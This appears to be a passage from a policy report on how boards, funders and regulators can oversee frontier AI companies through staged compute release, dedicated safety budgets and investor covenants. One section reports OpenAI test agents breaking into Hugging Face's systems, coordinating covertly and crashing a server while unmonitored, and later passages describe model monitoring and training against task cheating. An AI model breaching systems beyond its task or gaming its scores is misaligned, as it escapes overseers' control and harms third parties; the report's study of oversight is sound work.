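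The audit committee's work centres on the company's accounts, however, and no equivalent rule obliges a company to fund experts for a safety committee. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. With an audit committee's rights, the committee could hire its own specialists to test a model and make the company pay for the compute. OpenAI's Foundation already has a right to the company's staff and tools and is rich enough to hire outsiders too, but it seems to lack people whose job is to use these resources.

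Guaranteed funding and staged release of compute would work well together. The funding would help the committee decide what to ask for and check the answer, while control of the compute would give management a reason to answer on time.

### Objections to staged release

#### Directors' duties

Directors owe the company duties of loyalty and care, so a shareholder might complain that a committee was wasting $5 million a day to get a briefing. Delaware courts generally defer to directors who decide in good faith, on adequate information and without a personal interest. They defer less to directors who make no effort to learn about a central risk. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A committee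 that insists on a safety briefing before it releases more compute is probably in a stronger legal position than one that never asks for a briefing.

OpenAI's directors have further protection. Not For Private Gain confirms that the company's charter makes them consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security issues. Anthropic's directors have to balance its mission against shareholders' interests. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway to judge whether it is benefiting society, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). That leeway would protect a committee whether or not it ever held back compute.

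#### Dependence on management for facts

A board that withholds compute can only make managers disclose what they know, and sometimes they don't know enough. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain describes the earlier warning signs. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but did not understand the significance. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The company's tools for monitoring the agents' reasoning were not running on those tests.

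If the safety committee had demanded a briefing at the end of June, OpenAI might have honestly told it that there was no need to stop. The public doesn't know what OpenAI had told the committee by then. Still, at a briefing, a member with the right expertise might have asked why nobody was monitoring the agents.

Outsiders could fill some of the gap. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But Altman had promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. A committee that hired its own assessors, and could withhold compute until those assessors had the access they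 needed, would depend less on the company's invitation.

Employees are the other obvious source of information. Korbak and colleagues, who worked on safety at OpenAI until it dismissed them, addressed their letter to the safety committee among others. They warned that the company's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, the safety team might brief the committee more cautiously than it should, and the committee would have trouble noticing.

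#### Competitive delay

Managers will argue that rivals won't wait for a committee. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the core of the company's business plan is using AI to improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to rivals if this fails. He also reads the company as unwilling to slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Directors who accept that view will be reluctant to delay a training run for long.

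A good reply for routine briefings is that management can avoid most of the delay by delivering its results on time. In the invented example, the committee does not delay the company if management delivers its results by day 17 and those results raise no concerns.

The reply is weaker when the results are alarming. Suppose management expects that the committee would hold the run for three months after a candid briefing, but that the board would probably give in after a ten-day standoff if management refused to give one. Management would do better to refuse. Staged release would then get the committee the ordinary test results but not the most important ones, unless the directors had shown that they were prepared to fall behind a competitor.

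## Money and compute set aside for safety

A committee can release compute in stages only if a safety team can test a half-trained model within a few days, and the team needs its own compute for those tests. Dedicated safety funding is money or compute that a company promises, or that a law or contract reserves, for safety work. It protects resources for a stated purpose, as a floor or earmark does in an appropriations bill, but unlike a fence, it does not withhold resources from management until management is more open.

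### Why freezing a safety budget punishes the wrong people

Suppose a board committee asks management for a report on a failed test, gets no answer, and suspends the safety team's compute until the report arrives. The team's experiments stop, but management can lend the chips to a product team, so it gains compute for as long as it stays silent. If the safety team was writing the report, the suspension also delays it. Congress would make the same mistake if it fenced the CIA inspector general's budget to get documents from the CIA's director.

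Companies can move compute to other uses within days. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and moved it into higher-security environments. Over the next week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the allocation of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. Those percentages have different bases, so they don't show how many chips OpenAI moved, but it evidently put much of the compute to other uses.

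A protected budget can still help overseers indirectly. It pays for tests whose results they will want to see. It may also make the safety team more candid with directors, since a team has a reason to be careful about what it tells them if management can cut its compute next quarter.

### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of a promise about compute. In the opening paragraph, the company dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the team's effort. Further down, it dedicates the same 20% "over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment, and adds that it expects many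 teams to contribute.

OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, within days of both leaders' departures. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, who said that its compute never came close to 20% and that leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. Researchers could ask for "flex" compute between quarterly budget meetings, but senior staff routinely rejected the team's requests for that too.

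Five of these people said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss Sam Altman. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman was reinstated, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its share. One person disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the majority are right, the episode is a warning for overseers that a safety team without guaranteed compute can end up with less if its leader sides with the board and loses influence.

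When Leike left, he wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), another former employee, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

In April 2026 the New Yorker reported, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, that four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual resources at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Team members believed OpenAI was reserving better hardware for work that made money, but the company disputes this. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly replied that the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the pledge had been "a pretty effective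 retention tool".

According to the same passage, Altman talked about endowing a prize before settling on an in-house team. Executives would have found it much harder to reduce a prize fund held outside the company.

### What OpenAI later said it had promised

Five U.S. senators asked OpenAI in a July 2024 letter whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research, and if not, what the true percentage was. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment and that it had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. In a post reproduced by NDTV, Altman described the promise as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

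The 2023 announcement partly supports this account, since OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the compute specifically for superintelligence alignment. It described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to prevent misuse, bias and other harms, all of which "safety efforts" could include.

Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", which made the promise sound much bigger than the original. To use invented numbers, suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute when it made the pledge, and then used 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units over the next four years. The table applies several readings of the pledge to these numbers. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether OpenAI meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year.

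| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in equal parts | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 20% of whatever the company uses each year | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

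Safety gets 40 times as much compute under the largest reading as under the smallest. Under the equal-parts reading, the company fully keeps its promise even as safety's share of its compute falls from 5% to about 0.2%. That decline would matter to researchers who need to experiment on the newest models, because those experiments need more compute as the models grow.

The New Yorker's figure of 1–2% does not show whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the figure is a share of the company's compute, while the pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In the example, 1–2% of the first year's compute is one or two units, well short of the five that the equal-parts reading requires. But if the company had already been using compute at the second year's rate, 1–2% would be three to six units a year, which is roughly enough. OpenAI also has until July 2027 to use the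 rest of the pledged compute.

There is good evidence that OpenAI let down the team it had named in the announcement, since the anonymous accounts match what Leike and Saunders said under their own names. Showing that the company broke the pledge as worded is much harder, and an overseer trying to enforce it would have had the same difficulty.

### What an enforceable pledge needs

A promise of compute has to settle at least five things before anyone can enforce it:

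1. A base, meaning the total from which the percentage comes. All the compute a company uses in a quarter would be a better base than a total fixed on the day of the promise, provided that an hour on an old chip counts for less than an hour on a new one.
2. A period, with a minimum for each quarter, so that management can't put off most of the work until the final year.
3. A definition of safety work, with examples of what does not count.
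4. An auditor who can read the records of which jobs ran on which chips, and who reports to the board's safety committee instead of to the executives who allocate them.
5. A remedy if the company falls short.

OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured, to be used over four years, but set no minimum for any part of that period. The announcement did not disclose how much compute the company had secured, so outsiders could not work out what 20% came to. It also named no auditor and no remedy if OpenAI broke the pledge.

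Whether dedicated funding gives an overseer any leverage depends on the remedy when the company falls short. Suppose a company uses 75 units of compute in a quarter and has promised 10% to safety, or 7.5 units, but the safety team receives only 4.5. If management only has to apologize, it keeps the other three units. But if the company can't start another large training run until the team has received them, management has a strong reason to hand them over. The overseer would then be withholding something management wants, as Congress does with a fence, without cutting the safety team's budget.

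The company could put such a term in its charter, or OpenAI could put one in a contract with its Foundation. The committee would still learn only how much compute the team had used. To learn the team's findings as well, it would have to require a briefing as part of the same condition.

### Proposals and rules for minimum spending

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that funding for safety research should be comparable to funding for capability research, and estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

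A share of the current budget avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's pledge, because the minimum rises as the company grows. However, the proposal only sets a goal and names no one to check the figures or penalise a shortfall. "Ethical use" could also cover much ordinary product work. In April 2025, Hinton suggested to CBS News that companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety. CBS asked the companies it had mentioned how much they already devoted, and none gave a number.

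The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. A company that signs it promises that its management bodies will oversee the resources given to the people responsible for managing severe risks, and that these resources will be appropriate to the risks of its models. The resources include staff, money, compute, and access to information and knowledge, but European officials chose not to set a percentage for them.

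Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the code to show that it is complying with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code therefore has an outside enforcer, unlike OpenAI's pledge. Its main weakness is that the word "appropriate" is vague. A regulator could probably make a case against a company that kept refusing its safety team's requests for chips, but would find it hard to judge whether 4% or 8% of the company's compute was enough.

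### Boeing's $455 million

Boeing's dealings with American prosecutors are an example of a fixed sum with an outside enforcer. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the government by deceiving aviation regulators. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance programme, and let the company report on its own progress. In May 2024, four months after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement.

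Two months later Boeing agreed to plead guilty and to spend at least $455 million on safety and compliance over three years of probation, with an independent monitor checking its work. That is about $152 million a year, or 0.2% of Boeing's 2024 revenue of $66.5 billion. The sum was small for Boeing, but the deal set an amount and a period, the monitor would check compliance, and a court could punish a breach.

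The deal never took effect because Judge Reed O'Connor rejected it in December 2024. He objected to how the government would choose the monitor and to the minor role the deal left for the court. In May 2025 the Justice Department, by then under a new administration, reached a different agreement with Boeing, under which it would not prosecute. Boeing still had to spend the $455 million, but it no longer had to plead guilty, and a compliance consultant replaced the monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case that November at the government's request, but wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe.

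The renegotiated deal kept the money but dropped the guilty plea and the independent monitor. A company may well rather pay for safety than let an outsider inspect it, particularly when the payment is a small fraction of its revenue. An overseer of an AI company should therefore be wary if management offers a generous safety budget in return for weaker rights to see what the budget produces.

| | Amount | Who checks | If the company falls short |
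|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | No outside auditor | No stated remedy |
| Proposal by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | At least a third of AI research budgets | Nobody named | No stated remedy |
| EU code of practice | "Appropriate" to the model's risks | European Commission | Possible fine under the AI Act |
| Boeing's plea deal, 2024 (rejected) | At least $455 million over three years | Independent monitor | Return to court |
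| Boeing's agreement, 2025 | $455 million | Compliance consultant and prosecutors | Possible prosecution |

### What companies disclosed in 2026

Anthropic has since published the kind of number that CBS could not get. In September 2026 it estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development compute excludes the compute used to serve customers, so safety's share of all the company's compute was presumably lower. The estimate covers only one week, and Anthropic did not promise to keep the share at that level.

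IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays the company's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute is not a direct measure of the overall effort. This is reasonable, but if compute is most of the cost, Anthropic would still be far below the proposed third of research budgets. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on research compute and $1 billion on researchers' salaries. If safety gets 6% of the compute and 20% of the salaries, it receives $800 million, or about 7% of the total. Even if every researcher worked on safety, the figure would be only about 15%.

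Anthropic published the estimate as one of three measures of how fast AI is developing. Anthropic says it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Chips leave records of what ran on them, while staff time is harder to verify because a manager can describe the same employee's week in several ways. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company to monitor such measures. If these evaluators could check the safety share against the underlying records, they would serve as the auditor that OpenAI's pledge lacked.

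Mowshowitz thinks the company's October filing to sell shares understates its willingness to bear real costs for safety, because it is trying to look like a normal company to investors.

OpenAI disclosed a separate 20% figure, for the compute used to monitor its models. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company expanded the system that watches its models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing. Automated detectors continuously inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which can alert staff. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that this monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, which is the compute spent on running models. OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring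 adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026).

This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. It covers the compute used to run one safeguard, not research into aligning future systems. But OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The compute reserved for monitoring therefore grows automatically as those runs and evaluations increase, whereas a team with a fixed allocation has to argue for more every time the company expands.

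OpenAI also gave safety work priority during that period. It had paused many jobs until they could move to more secure systems, and it chose to move safety and alignment work first. When compute is scarce, going first may be worth more than getting a percentage of the compute. But management decided on both measures itself and, as far as the announcement shows, could also reverse them itself.

### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

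Money held outside a company is harder for its executives to divert. At the October 2025 reorganisation, the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", its term for work that helps society cope with the risks of AI, but it set no date for spending the money. Its early grants, $40.5 million from a $50 million fund for community nonprofits, had little to do with the safety of advanced models. In March 2026 it said it would give at least $1 billion over the following year, divided among health, AI resilience, the economic effects of AI and community programmes.

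One billion dollars is less than 1% of the Foundation's stake, which was worth $130 billion at the reorganisation. Critics argue that a charity whose own company expects to build transformative AI soon should spend much faster. Others reply that a new organisation can't give away billions well in its first year. Both points seem right to me in principle, but the choice of recipients matters more for oversight than the pace of spending.

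Most grants would not give the Foundation leverage over OpenAI's managers, who don't receive the money and would not miss it. Grants to outside researchers also don't protect the company's own safety teams, and could weaken them if executives cut internal research that the Foundation had started paying others to do.

Grants would help more if they paid people to check OpenAI. Outside grantees can normally study only the models and documents that OpenAI releases, but the Foundation has a right of access to the company's models and could hire specialists to use it. Their salaries would not depend on the managers they were examining, although most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

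### Objections to spending floors

A company that has to devote a percentage of its resources to safety can meet the target by relabeling existing work. In the earlier example, the invented company uses 2,700 units of compute in the fourth year after its pledge. If 900 of those units are inference that it has to monitor, the monitoring takes another 180 units at OpenAI's estimated rate. That is nine times the 20 units that the narrowest reading of the pledge required over all four years. If monitoring counts as a safety effort, the company can meet its pledge under that reading without giving its alignment researchers any more compute.

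Relabelling of this kind isn't necessarily dishonest, since monitoring does make models safer, but a single total doesn't show which kind of safety work is short of resources. Companies could publish separate figures for monitoring, testing before release, and research on future systems, but they would have to agree on the categories. According to Tech Brew, when the New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." A few months later, the company described alignment research as central to its mission.

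Spending is also a poor guide to whether a company is safe. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was already monitoring the training runs it considered most dangerous, but by its own account it did not monitor every run in which models used tools. It could have spent a third of its compute on safety and still left the crucial tests unmonitored. Safety's share of compute can also rise without any increase in the amount safety receives. If safety uses 6 units out of 100 and the company halves everything else, safety's share rises to 11%.

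A floor is better suited to preventing the more specific problem the Superalignment team described. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. With more compute, the team could have tried those ideas, though they might not have worked.

The hardest problem in defining safety work is that much of it makes models both safer and more capable. OpenAI's 2023 announcement lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, among its alignment methods, but the method also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. The Superalignment team's main goal was an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and such a system could presumably do other AI research too.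 In 2026 OpenAI was training its models not to cheat on tasks to earn high scores, an improvement that customers want as much as safety researchers do.

A definition of safety work that excluded everything with commercial value would discourage some of the most useful safety research, but one that included all of it would let a company count a large part of its ordinary development. An auditor could count only the safety share of a mixed project, but management would know far more about each project than the auditor and would have a reason to overstate that share.

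A safety committee can avoid part of this argument by asking management for a quarterly list of the compute requests it refused from safety teams, with the reasons. The committee could then see, for example, that management denied the alignment team chips for testing the newest model, without having to settle what fraction of a project is safety work. At OpenAI, such a list would have alerted the directors to the Superalignment team's shortage months before the team's leaders resigned.

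## Conditions set by investors, lenders and large customers

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute had no remedy if the company fell short. Investors and lenders rarely accept promises like that. Their contracts usually set out what the company must do, how the funder will check, and what the funder may do if the company fails. A safety promise in a funding contract might therefore be easier to enforce than one in a company announcement.

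### What happens when a company breaks a term

A covenant is a promise in a loan or investment contract that gives the funder a stated remedy if the company breaks it. It may require the company to deliver audited accounts, for example, or forbid it to sell a major subsidiary. An information right entitles an investor to certain information about the company. In start-up investing, it usually covers the accounts, the budget and a chance to question managers, and it normally ends when the company lists its shares. A tranche is one instalment of an investment, which the funder pays only if the company has met agreed conditions.

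Suppose a borrower fails to deliver a report that its loan contract requires. It usually has a few weeks to put this right. After that it is in default, and the lender can respond in several ways:

- It can demand early repayment of the whole loan. This may put the company in default on its other loans too, so lenders seldom do it over a missing document.
- It can refuse to lend any more until the report arrives.
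- It can charge a higher interest rate, if the contract allows this.
- It can waive the breach, often for a fee or in return for stricter terms.

Covenants that lenders care about do change how companies behave. In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (2012), Nini, Smith and Sufi found that American public companies tended to cut investment and acquisitions after breaking a financial covenant, and became more likely to replace their chief executive. But those covenants protected the lenders' own repayment.

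A held tranche works much like a congressional fence. The company knows how much money is being held and what it has to do to get it, and the funder can apply pressure without destroying anything. Unlike a congressional committee, an investor can insist on being satisfied before it pays, though the company can look for another investor.

### Terms in AI finance

In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, part of it from co-investors, starting with $10 billion in April. The second instalment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI changed how it divided profits among its owners, and $10 billion if it didn't, according to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). The deadline for the change was the end of 2025, or in some circumstances early 2026. OpenAI could look for other investors to make up the difference,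 according to Fortune (2025).

That October, SoftBank's board approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment in OpenAI on the condition that OpenAI complete its restructuring, according to a report in The Information relayed by Reuters (2025). OpenAI did so a few days later. SoftBank paid on December 26, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

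OpenAI met SoftBank's condition, but only partly because of SoftBank. It had announced plans to restructure before the deal and had its own reasons to want a structure that would let it sell shares to the public. The $20 billion at stake was mainly a reason to finish on time. OpenAI also had to settle with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were trying to secure safety terms while the company faced SoftBank's deadline.

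Paying in instalments does not by itself give a funder this kind of leverage. In February 2026, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, subject to "customary closing conditions", according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) sets out a plan to pay $10 billion at the start of each of three successive quarters. Neither announcement mentions a task for OpenAI like the one in the 2025 deal.

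Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI included a term that weakened a safety promise. OpenAI's charter said that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, put preserving this promise at the top of a list of safety demands, and Sam Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger, according to a New Yorker passage quoted by Mowshowitz. In that account, Altman denied the provision existed and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Under the provision, OpenAI could still have helped a rival, but Microsoft could have stopped the two from merging.

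Anthropic's funders have conditions of their own, and several of them also sell it computing power. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes the contracts attached to Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) quotes Amazon's own quarterly reports. The main terms are these:

| Funder | Money | Terms |
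|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $20 billion, of which $15 billion remained in July 2026 | Becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity; Amazon's stake is capped at 12% |
| Google | $30 billion | Google can tie it to revenue targets |
| Broadcom | $42 billion in notes, a form of loan | Covers only rent on chips; the interest rate is 9%, or 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period" |

Amazon's condition depends on Amazon's own deliveries, so Anthropic can't get the money by disclosing information. Amazon's shares in Anthropic also carry no voting rights. Google has an option to buy $10 billion of non-voting shares at the price set for the public sale. If Google buys them, it has to provide less under a separate financing arrangement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

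A supplier can have leverage over an AI company without investing in it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports, from SpaceX's prospectus, that Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month and that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could in principle demand safety information as a condition of continuing the rental. But it also builds competing AI models, so Anthropic would have good reason to suspect its motives.

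Under these published terms, money depends on revenue, chip deliveries, ownership and corporate structure, not on safety. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts under a rule that covers details a company considers both confidential and immaterial. The blacked-out parts could include a safety condition, but only if Anthropic considered it immaterial.

Some of the terms could still discourage caution. Anthropic's safety policy allows it to pause development, but if a pause caused it to miss Google's revenue targets, it might lose funding just as its income fell. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its compute bills continue. These pressures make it harder for the company to hold back a model, even though no funder has forbidden it to.

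### An invented safety covenant

The following covenant is invented. An investor agrees to put $12 billion into an AI company in four quarterly tranches of $3 billion, on these terms:

1. Three weeks before each payment, the company's head of safety sends a report directly to the investor. Management receives a copy at the same time but may not edit it.
2. The report lists every test in which a model crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds, every serious incident, every safety test that the company skipped or cut short, and every request for compute that management refused the safety teams.
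3. If the report is late, or an independent reviewer finds that it leaves out any of these items, the investor holds the next tranche until the company supplies what is missing.
4. Bad news in a complete report is not a reason to hold the money.
5. The company must tell the investor within two days if it dismisses the head of safety.

Without the fourth term, an alarming result could cost the company $3 billion, and management would press the head of safety to describe results mildly or run fewer tests. If the company loses money only for hiding a result, management has less reason to apply that pressure. The investor can still act on what it learns, for example by refusing to join the next funding round.

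#### How much pressure it would apply

The threat gives the investor less power than the $3 billion figure suggests, because the company may be able to replace the money. If it could borrow the same amount elsewhere at an interest rate 4 percentage points higher, refusing to report would cost it $120 million a year. If managers also thought the investor was 75% likely to waive the breach, the expected cost would be only $30 million a year. They would probably send a routine report to avoid that cost, but not one that might delay their next big model by months.

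The force of these conditions depends largely on how easily the company can raise money. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash when it filed, so it could have lost a $3 billion tranche and kept 98% of its reserves. A smaller company with $4 billion in cash and costs of $1 billion a month would run out in four months without new money.

Sharp falls in AI share prices, like those of autumn 2026, make it more expensive to replace existing funding. If the extra cost of borrowing rose from 4 percentage points to 15, refusing to report would cost $450 million a year before allowing for a waiver. Even Anthropic might become more dependent on its existing funders, since its compute commitments are several times its cash. The amounts in the table for Amazon, Google and Broadcom total as much as $87 billion, and few others could provide that much in a weak market.

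But a funder is also more reluctant to carry out its threat when money is scarce. Amazon raised the stated value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A shareholder like that could lose far more than the tranche it withheld if the news frightened other investors. The company's managers would know this, and might expect the funder to waive its conditions when they most needed the money.

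#### What the money pays for, and for how long

When a tranche is late, management decides what to cut, and it could choose the safety teams. To prevent that, the covenant would need to set a minimum budget for those teams or attach the condition to money that can be spent only on something management wants. Broadcom's notes come close to the second arrangement, because they fund quarterly rent on chips and Anthropic can't take the money in cash. A safety condition on similar notes would directly put a company's access to compute at risk, although a company with large reserves could pay the rent itself.

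An investor who pays in tranches also has nothing to withhold after the last one. SoftBank reached that point under its agreement when it made its December 2025 payment, whereas Congress decides an agency's budget every year. The invented covenant would lose its main remedy after the fourth payment. A loan covenant lasts longer, normally until the borrower repays, and a company that keeps borrowing will have to negotiate new ones.

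#### Who would read the report

Most investors do not employ people who can judge the quality of a dangerous-capability test. The independent reviewer could check that the report was complete and keep the most hazardous technical details from the funders. The head of safety would still work for management, so the reviewer would also need access to the underlying records.

In the United States, a company with listed shares generally can't give important unpublished information to selected investors unless they agree to keep it confidential, and those who receive it can't lawfully trade on it. Many funds would rather be free to sell their shares than get a quarterly safety report, so a lender that plans to hold its loan until repayment might be more willing to accept one.

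### Loans with sustainability targets

Lenders already attach social goals to some loans. In a sustainability-linked loan, the interest rate rises or falls depending on whether the borrower meets targets, for example on carbon emissions or workplace injuries. The borrower can spend the money on anything, and missing a target is normally not a default.

The adjustment is usually small, often between 0.025 and 0.1 percentage points. Anthropic was finalizing a $15 billion credit line before its filing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility*. If it borrowed the full amount and paid an extra 0.05 points for failing to deliver a safety report, the penalty would be $7.5 million a year, or about two hours of revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. Broadcom's rate rises by 4 percentage points during a Breach Period, 80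 times the 0.05-point increase.

The evidence on whether these loans change what borrowers do is not encouraging. Kim, Kumar, Lee and Oh found in *ESG Lending* that borrowers whose loan terms were poorly disclosed tended to get worse environmental and social ratings after borrowing. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed the market in 2023 and raised concerns about weak incentives, unambitious targets and conflicts of interest. Banks had their own sustainable-lending goals to meet, which gave them a reason to accept easy targets.

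Bonds with similar terms have provided a clearer test. Enel, an Italian energy company, promised investors an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest on some of its bonds if it missed a 2023 target for emissions from power generation. It missed the target, after Italy had kept coal plants running during the gas crisis, and the higher rate took effect. The penalty did not prevent the emissions, and a company can still choose to miss such a target if it is willing to pay the extra interest.

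Still, these loans are an imperfect guide to a safety covenant. Ratings are a noisy measure of conduct, and cutting emissions may take years of construction, whereas a company can send existing test results in an afternoon. A modest penalty might therefore be enough to make a company report its results, even if it were too small to make the company improve safety. The loans do suggest that the investor should hold back a tranche of money until the report arrives, since the company could not get it released by paying a little more interest. They also suggest that the reviewer should not work for either side of the deal.

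### Whether funders would enforce a safety term

A funder can choose not to enforce a covenant. Funders of AI companies have strong reasons not to, because they usually gain when the company moves quickly. When Anthropic moves faster, Amazon's shares in Anthropic rise in value and Anthropic buys more of Amazon's computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A delay to a training run would hurt both the value of Amazon's shares in Anthropic and its cloud sales.

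SoftBank's position is similar. It borrowed $10 billion to pay the first of its three 2026 instalments, and it has to repay its lenders whether or not OpenAI is careful. In 2025 it used $20 billion of leverage over OpenAI to get a corporate structure that suited investors. Other investors had pressed for Altman's return after the board dismissed him in 2023.

Competition among funders makes the problem worse. An investor that insists on a safety report may lose the deal to one that doesn't, especially when the company is offered more money than it needs. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and could presumably have done without any single investor that insisted on such a report. Conditions on loans from groups of banks are also weaker because lenders holding more than half of the debt can usually waive a breach on behalf of the rest.

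The parties could write the covenant so that the funder can't waive it without written consent from, for example, Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. The trustees would lose no money on the trust's stock if a tranche arrived late. But the funder and the company would both have to agree to this term at the start, and they could still cancel the contract later and sign a new one.

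#### Liability

A funder has more reason to enforce a reporting covenant if hidden dangers can cost it money. Suppose an investor's stake is worth $100 billion, and there is a 2% chance that a missing report would reveal a problem serious enough to cause a major accident. If the law made the company pay for the harm, the accident would halve the value of the stake, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the company could avoid most of the bill, the stake would lose only 5%, an expected loss of $100 million. Assuming the report would allow the company to prevent the accident, an investor that expected to lose $300 million by holding up the tranche would enforce the covenant in the first case and waive it in the second.

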